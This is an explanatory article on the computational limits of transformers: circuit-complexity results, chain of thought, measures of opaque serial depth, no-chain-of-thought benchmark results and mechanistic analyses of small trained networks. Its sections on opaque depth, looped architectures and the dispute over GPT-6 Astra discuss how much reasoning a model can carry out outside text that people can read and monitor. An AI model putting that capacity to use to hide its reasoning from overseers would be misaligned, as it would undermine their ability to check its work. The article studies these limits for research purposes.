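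The 2023 theorem showed that transformers can do no more than TC0, but left open whether they can solve every problem in it. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that with a fixed number of layers, logarithmic precision and polynomially many filler tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0. So if TC0 equals NC1, a padded transformer with a fixed number of layers could track five cups through a list of any length.

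Their proof used an idealized form of attention that averages over the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. In earlier work, small assumptions like this one had often changed the results. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that padded transformers are much less sensitive to such choices. With either softmax or idealized attention, they match AC0 at constant precision and TC0 at logarithmic precision. Widening the vectors or raising the precision further makes no difference. However, the softmax result allows the weights to vary with the length of the input, as long as a simple program can generate them, whereas a real model uses the same weights for every input.

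Depth helps when it grows with the input. A looped transformer can run more layers on longer inputs by repeating the same block of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that with padding and about log n repetitions, a looped transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC1, the counterpart of TC0 with logarithmic depth. These include tracking five cups and graph connectivity.

It's less clear how much padding helps in practice. In London and Kanade's experiments, two-layer transformers with a mask learned parity when given filler tokens but appeared unable to learn it without them. Attempts to use filler tokens in language models have had mixed results.

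### What chain of thought adds

A chain of thought adds depth because it adds forward passes. In the cups example, a model can write down the order of the cups after each instruction. Each pass then only has to apply one instruction to the last order written, and 64 instructions take 64 short lines of text.

How much this helps depends on how long the chain is allowed to be. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results for models with logarithmic precision:

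| Length of the chain | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| proportional to log n | nothing outside TC0 |
| proportional to n | only problems solvable in about n² steps on a Turing machine |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| unlimited | anything a computer can compute |

The short chain in the first row adds nothing that a TC0 circuit couldn't do already, because it has few possible contents. If the model writes only 0s and 1s, there are 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens. A circuit of constant depth can check all of them at the same time and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. About log n additional layers are more powerful, and are enough to track five cups, because each layer can update the vectors at every position, while each step of a chain adds only one token.

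The proofs for longer chains show how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Because the transformer can't store the whole tape in one vector, each token it writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol the machine wrote and whether it moved left or right. To find the symbol the machine is reading now, the transformer uses attention to add up all the moves, which gives the current position on the tape. It then uses attention again to find the last time the machine was at that position and read off what it wrote there.

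With a long enough chain of thought, a transformer can in principle run any efficient algorithm, including those whose steps must happen one after another. This takes longer than using filler tokens, because a transformer can process all the filler tokens in parallel in a single pass but needs 10,000 passes to generate a chain of 10,000 tokens.

### Does constant depth rule out algorithms?

A single forward pass can run an algorithm even though its depth is always the same, so fixed depth alone doesn't show that a transformer is doing something closer to pattern matching. Sorting by counting, finding all the carries at once, and locating the car in two rounds are all algorithms that run at constant depth. They look unfamiliar because people usually work through such problems one step at a time, and a transformer has to do as much as possible in parallel.

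Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) gave an even clearer counterexample by constructing a transformer with 2d layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d if the prompt contains a description of the circuit and its input. The weights are the same for every such circuit, so the network acts as an interpreter for a whole class of programs and runs each one in a single forward pass.

The theorem doesn't support the view that transformers run short programs, either. A table of two-digit sums and a bag of heuristics for the same sums both fit within TC0, so we can't determine which of these a model has learned from the fact that its forward pass is in TC0.

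The depth limit matters for problems that seem to require many steps in sequence, such as evaluating a Boolean circuit of any depth. The interpreter above can't do this because it only handles circuits up to depth d. Theorists believe that such problems are far outside TC0, and that even a number of layers proportional to log n would not be enough. If they are right, any transformer that answers in one pass must get some sufficiently long inputs wrong. It may have an algorithm for short or simple cases, or heuristics that work on typical ones, but it can't have an algorithm for the whole problem. It could still score very well on a test, because the theorem concerns exact answers on all inputs, and the hard inputs may be rare.

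Even this conclusion is about inputs of unlimited length, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, and real models have a maximum. For inputs up to some fixed length, every problem has a circuit of constant depth, because a large enough table can store all the answers. We therefore can't tell from membership in TC0 what a particular model does with 1,000 tokens. We have to compare the number of layers with the number of steps that must happen in sequence. Tracking five cups through 1,000 instructions takes only ten rounds of pairing, or 45 layers in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, and GPT-3 has 96. But if a computation has 1,000 steps that can't be combined this way, and each layer can complete only one or two, 96 layers are far too few, and the model has to write out intermediate results or guess.

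## Whether the depth limit binds real models

The number of layers in a model only roughly measures how many steps it can take before it has to output a token. Each layer contains many operations that must run in sequence, and different architectures divide the work into layers differently. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a more exact measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something a person can read, such as a chain-of-thought token.

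### Counting the steps in one pass

The count uses circuits like those of complexity theory, except that each wire carries a number instead of a bit. A gate can add or multiply two numbers, pick the larger of two, or apply a function such as an exponential to one number. The number of steps is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A circuit can add separate pairs of numbers at the same time, as with the cup rearrangements, so adding four numbers takes two steps and adding 4,096 takes 12.

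Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output.

1. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and sets a negative result to zero (1 step). That makes 2 steps.
2. In the second, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the four products (2 steps) and sets a negative result to zero (1 step). That makes 4 steps.
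3. The output neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps). That makes 3 steps.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Width has little effect on it, since using 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four would only raise it to 25.

They applied the same method to Gemma 3, a family of Google models with public weights. For the version with 27 billion weights, the depth of a forward pass on T tokens is at most

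11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

At the model's full context of 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithm of the length is 17 and the total is 11,662 steps. Doubling the length adds only 20 steps. A chain of thought of any length doesn't add to the total, because each token is readable and the count restarts after it.

The figure is an upper bound. A model's true depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody has a practical way to find that circuit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count the steps in one circuit they know to be correct. Their automatic calculator gives 14,856 for the same Gemma model, 27% more than the hand count, because it misses simplifications such as folding two sums into one.

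Even an exact figure would describe only what the architecture allows, and the trained weights might use very little of it. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so each layer accounts for about 190 steps, most of them additions inside matrix multiplications. A layer takes all 190 steps whether it recalls a fact or contributes almost nothing. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for tracking five cups, one round of pairing takes four layers, or about 750 steps by this count. A model with a bound in the thousands may therefore be able to do only a few steps of what a person would call reasoning.

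### How depth has changed over time

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) replaces that judgement with a rule. Under this rule, a token interrupts the count if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human-made material, its meaning comes from that training, and nobody has since modified the model to treat it as another kind of data. Ordinary later training doesn't affect the result, even if it makes the chain of thought hard to follow. A developer can therefore work out a model's depth before training it.

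They also allow each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. For a standard transformer, the depth is then roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the vectors in the residual stream, and S the number of tokens. For GPT-3, with 96 layers, vectors of 12,288 numbers and 2,048 tokens, this gives 96 × (56 + 11 + 17) = 8,064. The post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate of only about 400 serial operations for the same model. The network is the same in both cases, so such a large gap must come from what counts as one operation. Depth figures are useful only for comparing models that someone has counted in the same way, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report theirs as a multiple of a public model's.

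Sheffield and colleagues found that, in models with public weights, depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly over recent years. Among these models, none that uses a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, about twice that of GPT-3. Two recent models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have unusually high depth for their number of layers. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Sheffield and colleagues attribute this to their definition of depth, which gives full weight to long chains of operations that each take very little compute. Developers have mostly made models compute for longer by having them write more text.

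### What happens when researchers erase the chain

A fixed-depth model that must get some inputs wrong could still be right nearly all the time. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that constant-depth circuits can reach on randomly drawn inputs.

Their main test task, also used by Merrill and Sabharwal, is composing a list of permutations drawn at random from the 60 even permutations of five objects. For long lists, the accuracy ceiling is no better than the 1 in 60 expected from guessing, assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. They also prove that if a model's chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on it, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, regardless of its training. This is because writing the replacement and then answering takes a fixed number of passes, and a fixed number of constant-depth circuits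 in a row still has constant depth.

Researchers trained four-layer transformers to write the running result after each permutation. The models were right every time on lists of up to 128 permutations. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing.

Other models had to answer without a chain. To make learning easier, the researchers showed them the correct running result at every position during training. Two-layer models could follow about the first 8 permutations in a list, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. So the number of layers did limit these models. However, to follow 110 permutations one at a time, each of the eight layers would have to handle about 14, so the models probably combined many steps in parallel.

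Depth was not the only obstacle. He and colleagues also tested a different set of 60 operations, for which a fixed number of layers is enough at every length. The ceiling there is 100%, but training did not produce a method that reaches it. The four-layer models without a chain scored only 25% on lists of 128, which is the score a model gets by using counts to work out the part of the answer that doesn't depend on order and guessing the rest.

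The same problem affects their test of larger models. They described the permutations in words, as rotations of an object, to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. With its chain of thought, the largest was right 62% of the time for four rotations and 29% for eight. Without a chain, no model exceeded 3% at any length. The depth limit can't explain these failures. Four permutations need only two rounds of pairing, or 13 layers in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, and all these models have more layers than that. The models did equally badly on two tasks with a ceiling of 100%, one of which amounts to adding numbers on a 60-hour clock.

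He and colleagues then tested four open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics benchmarks with unknown ceilings. They let each model write a chain of thought, then replaced it with filler and forced an immediate answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and by 69 on the 2025 AIME.

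He and colleagues interpret the remaining accuracy, 13% to 33% on MATH-500, as the share of problems a model can solve without serial computation. Their theorem supports only the weaker claim that this accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, which could be far higher. For example, a model that had learned never to answer without a chain would lose all its accuracy if the chain were erased, even on problems as simple as 2 + 2.

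Their other experiments suggest that the models do depend on the chain in this way. When Qwen3-32B could see only the first half of its chain on the 2024 AIME, it answered 33% of the problems correctly, and that half already stated the answer in 38% of cases. With three quarters of the chain, it answered 60% correctly, and the answer was already stated in 68% of cases. Shuffling the sentences barely affected accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the whole chain. So the last pass seems mainly to find an answer in the text and copy it. Little in training would have prepared that pass to solve the whole problem from filler.

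Erasing a chain therefore shows how much a model relies on it. To measure what a model can do without one, researchers have to train it that way, as He and colleagues did with their small networks, or ask a capable model to answer immediately.

### What models can solve without writing

Older language models often failed two-hop questions when they had to answer immediately, even when they could answer both parts separately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" A model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song, then recall whom he married.

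GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is much better at answering without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on 37 benchmarks, requiring it to answer immediately, and the software recorded no hidden reasoning tokens. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. The paper estimates Astra's at between 8 minutes and an hour, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

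This estimate depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that Astra would fail all ten of the imaginary benchmarks they added, which had tasks of 2 to 96 hours. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the real benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. The original data gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, and adding the assumed failures reduced it to 19 minutes.

The individual scores are more informative:

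| Task, answered without written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra's instruction not to reason was more insistent than the other models', which may explain a little of the difference. It improved least on sudoku, where people usually have to make many deductions that build on one another.

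The mathematics score also shows why the erasure results are weak evidence about ceilings. A model answered 77% of competition problems immediately, so such problems probably don't generally require a written chain, although these were not the same problems that He and colleagues tested.

Rohan Subramani tested longer chains of facts by writing 24 new prompts and giving each to Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at least 20 times. One question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one after whom Belgrade's airport is named. Subramani made it harder by replacing "Belgrade" with longer and longer descriptions of the city:

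| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| by name | 100% | 30% |
| as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Accuracy would fall with each added fact even if the model had unlimited depth, because it might recall any of the facts wrongly. But Einstein's birthplace is one of the easier facts here, and adding it had a large effect. That fits better with a model that runs out of sequential steps, although 20 attempts at one question are not much evidence. Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. Astra may also have answered some questions without taking every step, for example by directly associating two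 distant parts of the question.

If these estimates are roughly right, the depth limit binds real models early. A forward pass has thousands of elementary steps but can recall only a handful of facts in sequence when each depends on the one before. Following links is apparently easier than recalling facts, since Astra handled ten lookups without error. The length of procedure that fits into a pass depends on what each step requires, so no single number can describe it.

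Some failures are not caused by the depth limit. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*, Ryan Greenblatt found that models as old as Claude 3 Opus answer mathematics problems better if the prompt also contains meaningless filler or repeats the problem. In the tests of Astra, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. Filler adds room for parallel work but no layers, so the model must already have had enough depth for the problems that filler helped it solve. But on a benchmark of numerical strategy questions, ten filler tokens lowered Astra's score by 14 points.

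### Loops and feedback

Two changes to the transformer would raise the depth limit. The simpler one is the looped transformer, which runs a block of layers repeatedly with the same weights, starting each run from the result of the last. A block of 32 layers that runs twice therefore has the same depth as 64 ordinary layers, with half as many weights to store. Looping adds hidden computation before each token, just as extra layers would, but Raschka points out that it does not in itself suppress a chain of thought.

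Developers can change a model's number of loops more easily than its number of layers. In 2025 Geiping and colleagues built Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion weights. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, they trained it with 32 loops on average, and it could make use of 64. In other looped models, performance becomes unpredictable beyond the number of loops used in training. Larger models have also tended to use fewer loops. Ouro used four in 2025, and Loopie, which has 20 billion weights, used two in 2026. At these sizes, more loops are evidently not always worth the extra computation.

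Latent feedback changes what one forward pass hands to the next. In an ordinary transformer, only the chosen token goes back to the first layer, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it carries less than 16 bits of information. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, also send back the whole vector from the top layer. The first layer then receives

(A h) ⊙ σ(B e)

where h is the top vector from the previous token, e is the embedding of the token the model has just chosen, and A and B are learned matrices. The function σ turns each number in B e into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The token thus controls how much of each part of the vector gets through.

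Wang and colleagues trained models with a billion weights this way. These models did about as well as standard models trained on roughly one and a half times as much text, and often wrote shorter chains of thought. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let every layer draw on the deeper layers of the previous token. This raised a four-billion-weight model's average accuracy on 17 benchmarks from 45.1% to 47.0%.

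Wang and colleagues stress that feedback adds no depth in the usual sense, since generating T tokens with L layers takes a number of steps proportional to T × L with or without it. Sheffield and colleagues count it as an enormous increase. Both are right, because the second group counts only the steps a computation can take without passing through readable text. In an ordinary transformer, a computation that runs through many tokens has to pass through each one as text, but with feedback it can also pass through the vectors. If one pass has a depth of 5,000, feedback raises the opaque depth of a 1,000-token answer from 5,000 to 5 million.

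Today's feedback models probably don't use anything like this. During training, Wang and colleagues approximated the feedback by running the whole text through the network several times, with each run carrying information one token further. The vectors stopped changing after three runs, so on ordinary text, feedback from more than a few tokens back made almost no difference. Models trained on problems that reward long hidden computations might behave differently.

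### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model as a looped transformer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, reports that several safety researchers objected that the design would move reasoning out of the readable text or encourage other companies to go further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused and said that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

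Kahn writes that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping. Pachocki gave a limit on depth without mentioning loops, and promised more details later. The section on training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't discuss the architecture. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* estimates three or four loops, but this is a guess based on Pachocki's statement.

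The statement is also consistent with a substantial change. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, and Pachocki did not say whether the comparison covers one token or a whole answer. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. Greenblatt objected that the statement would also be true of a model whose number of loops OpenAI can adjust but currently keeps low.

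Doubling the depth might be enough to explain Astra's results. Earlier research suggested that the time horizon for answers without written steps doubles when a model has 1.3 times as many layers. At that rate, twice as many layers would multiply the horizon by about six, from GPT-5.5's three minutes to almost twenty, which is within the range estimated for Astra. But the researchers had little confidence in the 1.3 figure, and repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

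Subramani suggests that loops may help by letting a model reuse its early layers, a benefit that depth figures don't measure. An ordinary model can use a fact stored in an early layer only if it needs that fact early in the pass. If it identifies the city in a question at layer 50, it can no longer retrieve the name of the city's airport from layer 20. A looped model runs layer 20 again. This would explain why Astra does so well on chains of facts without being much deeper than GPT-4, but nobody outside OpenAI can test the explanation without access to the model's internals.

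## What small trained transformers turn out to compute

Researchers can examine small transformers far more completely than large ones, and in a few cases they have worked out nearly the whole computation a network learned. These networks got their weights from ordinary training, unlike compiled models such as Tracr's.

### Addition on a clock

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the way hours on a clock start again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this with numbers from 0 to 112 and a divisor of 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

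The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and compares the result with the angle of every possible answer. It has no clock hand to turn, so it works with the coordinates of points on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 works like this:

1. The embedding places each number on the circle, with 30 degrees for each hour. Seven is at 210 degrees, and the cosine and sine of that angle are its coordinates, (−0.87, −0.50). Eight is at 240 degrees, or (−0.50, −0.87).
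2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these coordinates using the standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum, where a and b are the two angles:

   cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

   sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, which is three o'clock. The final matrices give each possible answer a logit proportional to cos(a + b − c), where c is the answer's angle. The cosine is 1 for 3, 0.87 for 2 and 4, and −1 for 9, which is on the opposite side of the clock.

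The right answer leads its neighbours by only 0.13 here, and on a circle of 113 numbers it would lead by less than 0.002. The network therefore adds up the results from several circles with different step sizes, or frequencies. If a second circle has 150 degrees for each hour, the answer 3 again gets 1, but 2 and 4 are now 150 degrees away from it and get −0.87. With both circles, 3 has a total of 2 and no other answer has more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles.

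Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 each closely followed a formula built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency. To test this description, they replaced these neurons' activations with the formulas' values, and the accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced the network's error by 70%. So the formulas account for almost everything useful that the network does, and most of what they leave out is noise.

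### How the network switched from memorizing to adding

This network also showed grokking, the late switch from memorized answers to a general solution. It soon got every training pair right, but it failed on most new pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could track memorization and the general solution separately. They deleted those frequencies from the logits to measure how much the network still relied on memorized answers, and kept only those frequencies to measure how well the general solution worked alone.

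For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized. The general method then grew steadily stronger until about pass 9,400, although accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. The memorized answers faded over the next 4,600 passes, and accuracy on new pairs jumped only then. The main cause seems to be weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks all the weights. The general method needs smaller weights than a table of memorized answers, so weight decay favours it. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty, and there was no delay when they had enough training data.

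For thousands of passes, this network contained both a partial lookup table and a partial algorithm, and its perfect score on the training data did not reflect the change. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the dominance of particular frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random initial weights give some frequencies an early advantage.

### A second method for the same sums

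A small change to the architecture can lead to a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add on a clock with 59 hours, using attention heads that gave every position the same fixed weight. It learned to add perfectly, but it used a method they call the Pizza instead of the one described above, which they call the Clock.

The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but then it averages the two points. On a 12-hour clock, the average of 7 and 8 is (−0.68, −0.68), that of 6 and 9 is (−0.5, −0.5), and that of 1 and 2 is (0.68, 0.68). All three pairs add up to 3 on the clock, and all three averages are on the same line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, so the network only needs to find the line nearest to the average, like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

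A network can do this with absolute values alone. If x and y are the coordinates of the average, one version of the method computes |x| − |y|, then does the same with the axes turned by 45 degrees. For 7 and 8 the results are 0 and 0.97, and the point (0, 0.97) is at 90 degrees, or three o'clock. The trained networks used a more complicated version of this method. An MLP can easily produce absolute values because it sets negative numbers to zero. The Clock has to multiply coordinates, which is easier with normal attention.

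The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, which helped the researchers identify it. Such pairs average to the centre, where all the lines meet, so it can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, even though the answers differ. When Zhong and colleagues left the network only one circle, its accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed completely for certain distances between the two numbers. A network trained with normal attention showed no such pattern. Using several circles largely solves the problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

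Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention partway between fixed and normal. As attention became more normal, the networks switched fairly abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock, and some appeared to combine the two. Many fitted neither. Among transformers with perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer placed the numbers on nearly exact circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The researchers used a strict cut-off for what counts as a circle, but they left most of the other networks unexplained, so the best-understood example in the field covers only a minority of the networks that solve the task.

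Both methods are algorithms because each has definite steps that work for every pair of numbers. Correct answers alone don't show which one a network runs, and the same is true of Sun and Toneva's six programs.

Whether these are two algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that both are versions of one method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10, because no other number in that range is in both the list 3, 10, 17 and so on and the list 10, 23, 36 and so on. In the networks, each neuron is active for a group of answers that are close together on its own circle, and the right answer is the one the groups have in common. This description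 fitted MLPs and transformers with one to four layers.

Described this way, the network resembles a bag of heuristics, because each neuron only narrows down the answer and the logits add up the results. But one short formula generates all the neurons' rules, so the network counts as running an algorithm by the criterion suggested in the discussion of Othello-GPT.

It is less clear that networks solve related tasks in the same way. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the Clock to other operations, including composing permutations. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm*, a later team found a different mechanism in permutation networks trained under identical conditions, so a detailed and plausible account of even a tiny network can turn out to be wrong.

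### Searching a tree backward

Modular addition takes only a few steps, so Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied a task with a longer chain of steps. The prompt lists in random order the links of a tree with 16 nodes, then gives a goal and the starting node at the top. The model has to output the path from the top to the goal. Wherever the tree branches, it must work out in a single forward pass which branch leads to the goal. A transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer, trained on 150,000 trees, found the complete path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

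The model searches the tree backward from the goal. Every node except the top one has exactly one parent, so a search that moves up the tree never has to choose between branches. For example, if the links are 1→2, 1→3, 3→5 and 5→9, and the model is at node 1 with node 9 as its goal, it traces the path back from 9 to 5, then to 3, then to 1.

1. In the first layer, the head copies each parent to the position of its child, so the position of 9 in the link 5→9 now also records 5. At the last position of the prompt, the head copies in the goal, 9.
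2. In the second layer, the head at the last position attends to the link that ends in 9 and copies its parent, 5.
3. In the third layer, the head attends to the link that ends in 5 and copies 3.
4. In the fourth layer, the head attends to the link that ends in 3 and copies 1. This is the model's current node, so the next step is 3.

Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. They work like induction heads, except that they copy the token before the match instead of the one after it.

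The first layer prepares the links and each later layer climbs one level, so six layers can climb five levels. To check this, the researchers took pairs of trees with the same node at a given height above the goal and swapped the output of the head responsible for that height between the two trees. If this description is right, the swap should make no difference. The model kept almost all of its performance for paths of up to five steps.

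When the goal is further away, the model uses two other methods. It runs the same backward search in parallel from other nodes, at positions not otherwise needed, such as commas, and then joins the pieces. Replacing the activations at these positions had almost no effect on paths of up to five steps but a large effect on longer ones. The last two layers also apply a heuristic that favours children of the current node that have children of their own, since a path can't continue through a node without children.

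This network therefore contains both an algorithm and a heuristic, and its number of layers limits how deep the algorithm can search by itself. The researchers analysed only prompts that listed the links from the bottom of the tree upward, though they saw signs of similar mechanisms for other orders. The depth limit disappears if the model can write out its search. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to find paths with a chain of thought, including in trees unlike those in training.

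### Keeping track of permutations

Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments left open whether trained networks combine permutations in pairs. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined the internals of such networks. They trained language models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects, starting from pretrained models or from random weights. After each permutation, the model had to give the current order of the objects.

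They first predicted how each possible method would respond to an intervention. They changed the first permutation in a sequence, then copied activations from the original run into the altered one, at every position up to a chosen point in a chosen layer. If this restored the original answer, the copied activations contained the information still needed to produce it. The number of positions that must be copied should grow by one with each layer if the model applies one permutation per layer, and roughly double with each layer if it combines permutations in pairs.

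The doubling pattern appeared in some models, while others first computed the parity of the result. Any permutation can be made by a series of swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which is the same for every such series. A model can find the parity of the final order by counting the odd permutations in the sequence, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders of five objects. In the models that used parity, some early heads attended mainly to the odd permutations. Later layers computed the rest of the answer, apparently by combining permutations in pairs.

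Li and colleagues found no sign of models applying permutations one at a time, and no model that used the constant-depth method that exists for three objects. Models of both types were accurate up to roughly the training length and then got worse quickly. Those that only combined permutations in pairs generally did better on longer sequences. In the others, parity stayed correct on longer sequences than the order did, and the second stage seemed fragile and may have relied partly on memorization.

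Which method a model learned depended partly on chance, and changing only the order of the training data was sometimes enough to switch it. Pythia models, a family of open language models, tended to learn the pairing method if they were pretrained and the parity method otherwise. First training a model to predict parity pushed it towards the parity method.

The evidence here is weaker than for modular addition. Li and colleagues point out that a model using one of these methods must show the matching pattern, but that a model doing something more complicated may show it too. They did not account for the models' individual neurons and weights.

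### Translating a transformer into a program

Each of these analyses took a lot of manual work and started from a guess about the algorithm. Huang and colleagues (2026) automated much of the process with a method that translates a trained transformer into a program in D-RASP, a new dialect of RASP, and then removes every unnecessary part of the program.

The translation is possible because the residual stream is a sum. At the start, each vector is the sum of a token part and a position part. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, each of which also has two parts, so the score expands into four terms, just as (a + b)(c + d) does. Each term becomes a line of the program, so one line compares tokens with tokens, another compares tokens with positions, and so on. The head's output splits the same way, into parts that become new variables for the next layer. Unlike the original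 RASP, D-RASP uses softmax, so it can reproduce the uneven weights of real attention heads. Most of its variables refer to tokens or positions, which makes the matrices between them much easier to read than the model's own.

Layer normalization doesn't fit this scheme. It divides each vector by a measure of how spread out its entries are. That measure depends on all the parts of the vector together, so the parts can no longer be separated. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the measure (the "linear layer norm assumption"). They proved that if this assumption holds exactly, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the transformer. In practice, they train the constants and check whether the model still behaves almost the same way.

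The resulting program is exact but far too long to read. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and the program needs a line for every pair of variables that a head can compare. A one-layer model trained to find the most frequent symbol in a string became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model trained on the same task became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

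Next, an automatic procedure prunes the program by deleting lines or replacing them with constants where this doesn't change the model's predictions much. It works on groups of lines first, so it never has to write out the full program. It then tries to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple operations from a library, such as "attend to the previous position". On the task of finding the most frequent symbol, both programs shrank to the same three lines, which compute each symbol's share of the string and output the symbol with the largest share.

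Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the final program matches the model's output at every relevant position on at least 90% of test inputs. They compare the program's output with the model's rather than with the correct answer, so a faithful program should also reproduce the model's mistakes. The 90% threshold is a judgement call, and a successful program may differ from the model on up to one test input in ten.

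### A recovered program for matching brackets

One model learned which symbols can come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. In simplified notation, its program is:

```
share  = aggregate(all, token)
output = rule(share)
```

The first line computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that begins every string. The second determines which symbols are allowed next. An opening bracket is allowed if the string so far has fewer than four unclosed brackets, a closing bracket if at least one is unclosed, and the end of the string if none is.

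The start marker matters because the shares of opening and closing brackets don't by themselves give the number of unclosed brackets. After "(()", the shares are 1/2 for opening brackets, 1/4 for closing brackets and 1/4 for the marker. The marker occurs exactly once, so a share of 1/4 stands for one symbol. The share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by 1/4, so one bracket is unclosed. Another bracket of either kind may follow, but the string can't end yet. The same calculation works at any length if the shares are precise enough.

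The method didn't find a library operation for the second line, so the researchers worked out the rule by checking how the line responded to sample inputs. The library was enough in other cases, such as copying a string without repeated symbols, where the method automatically recovered an induction head.

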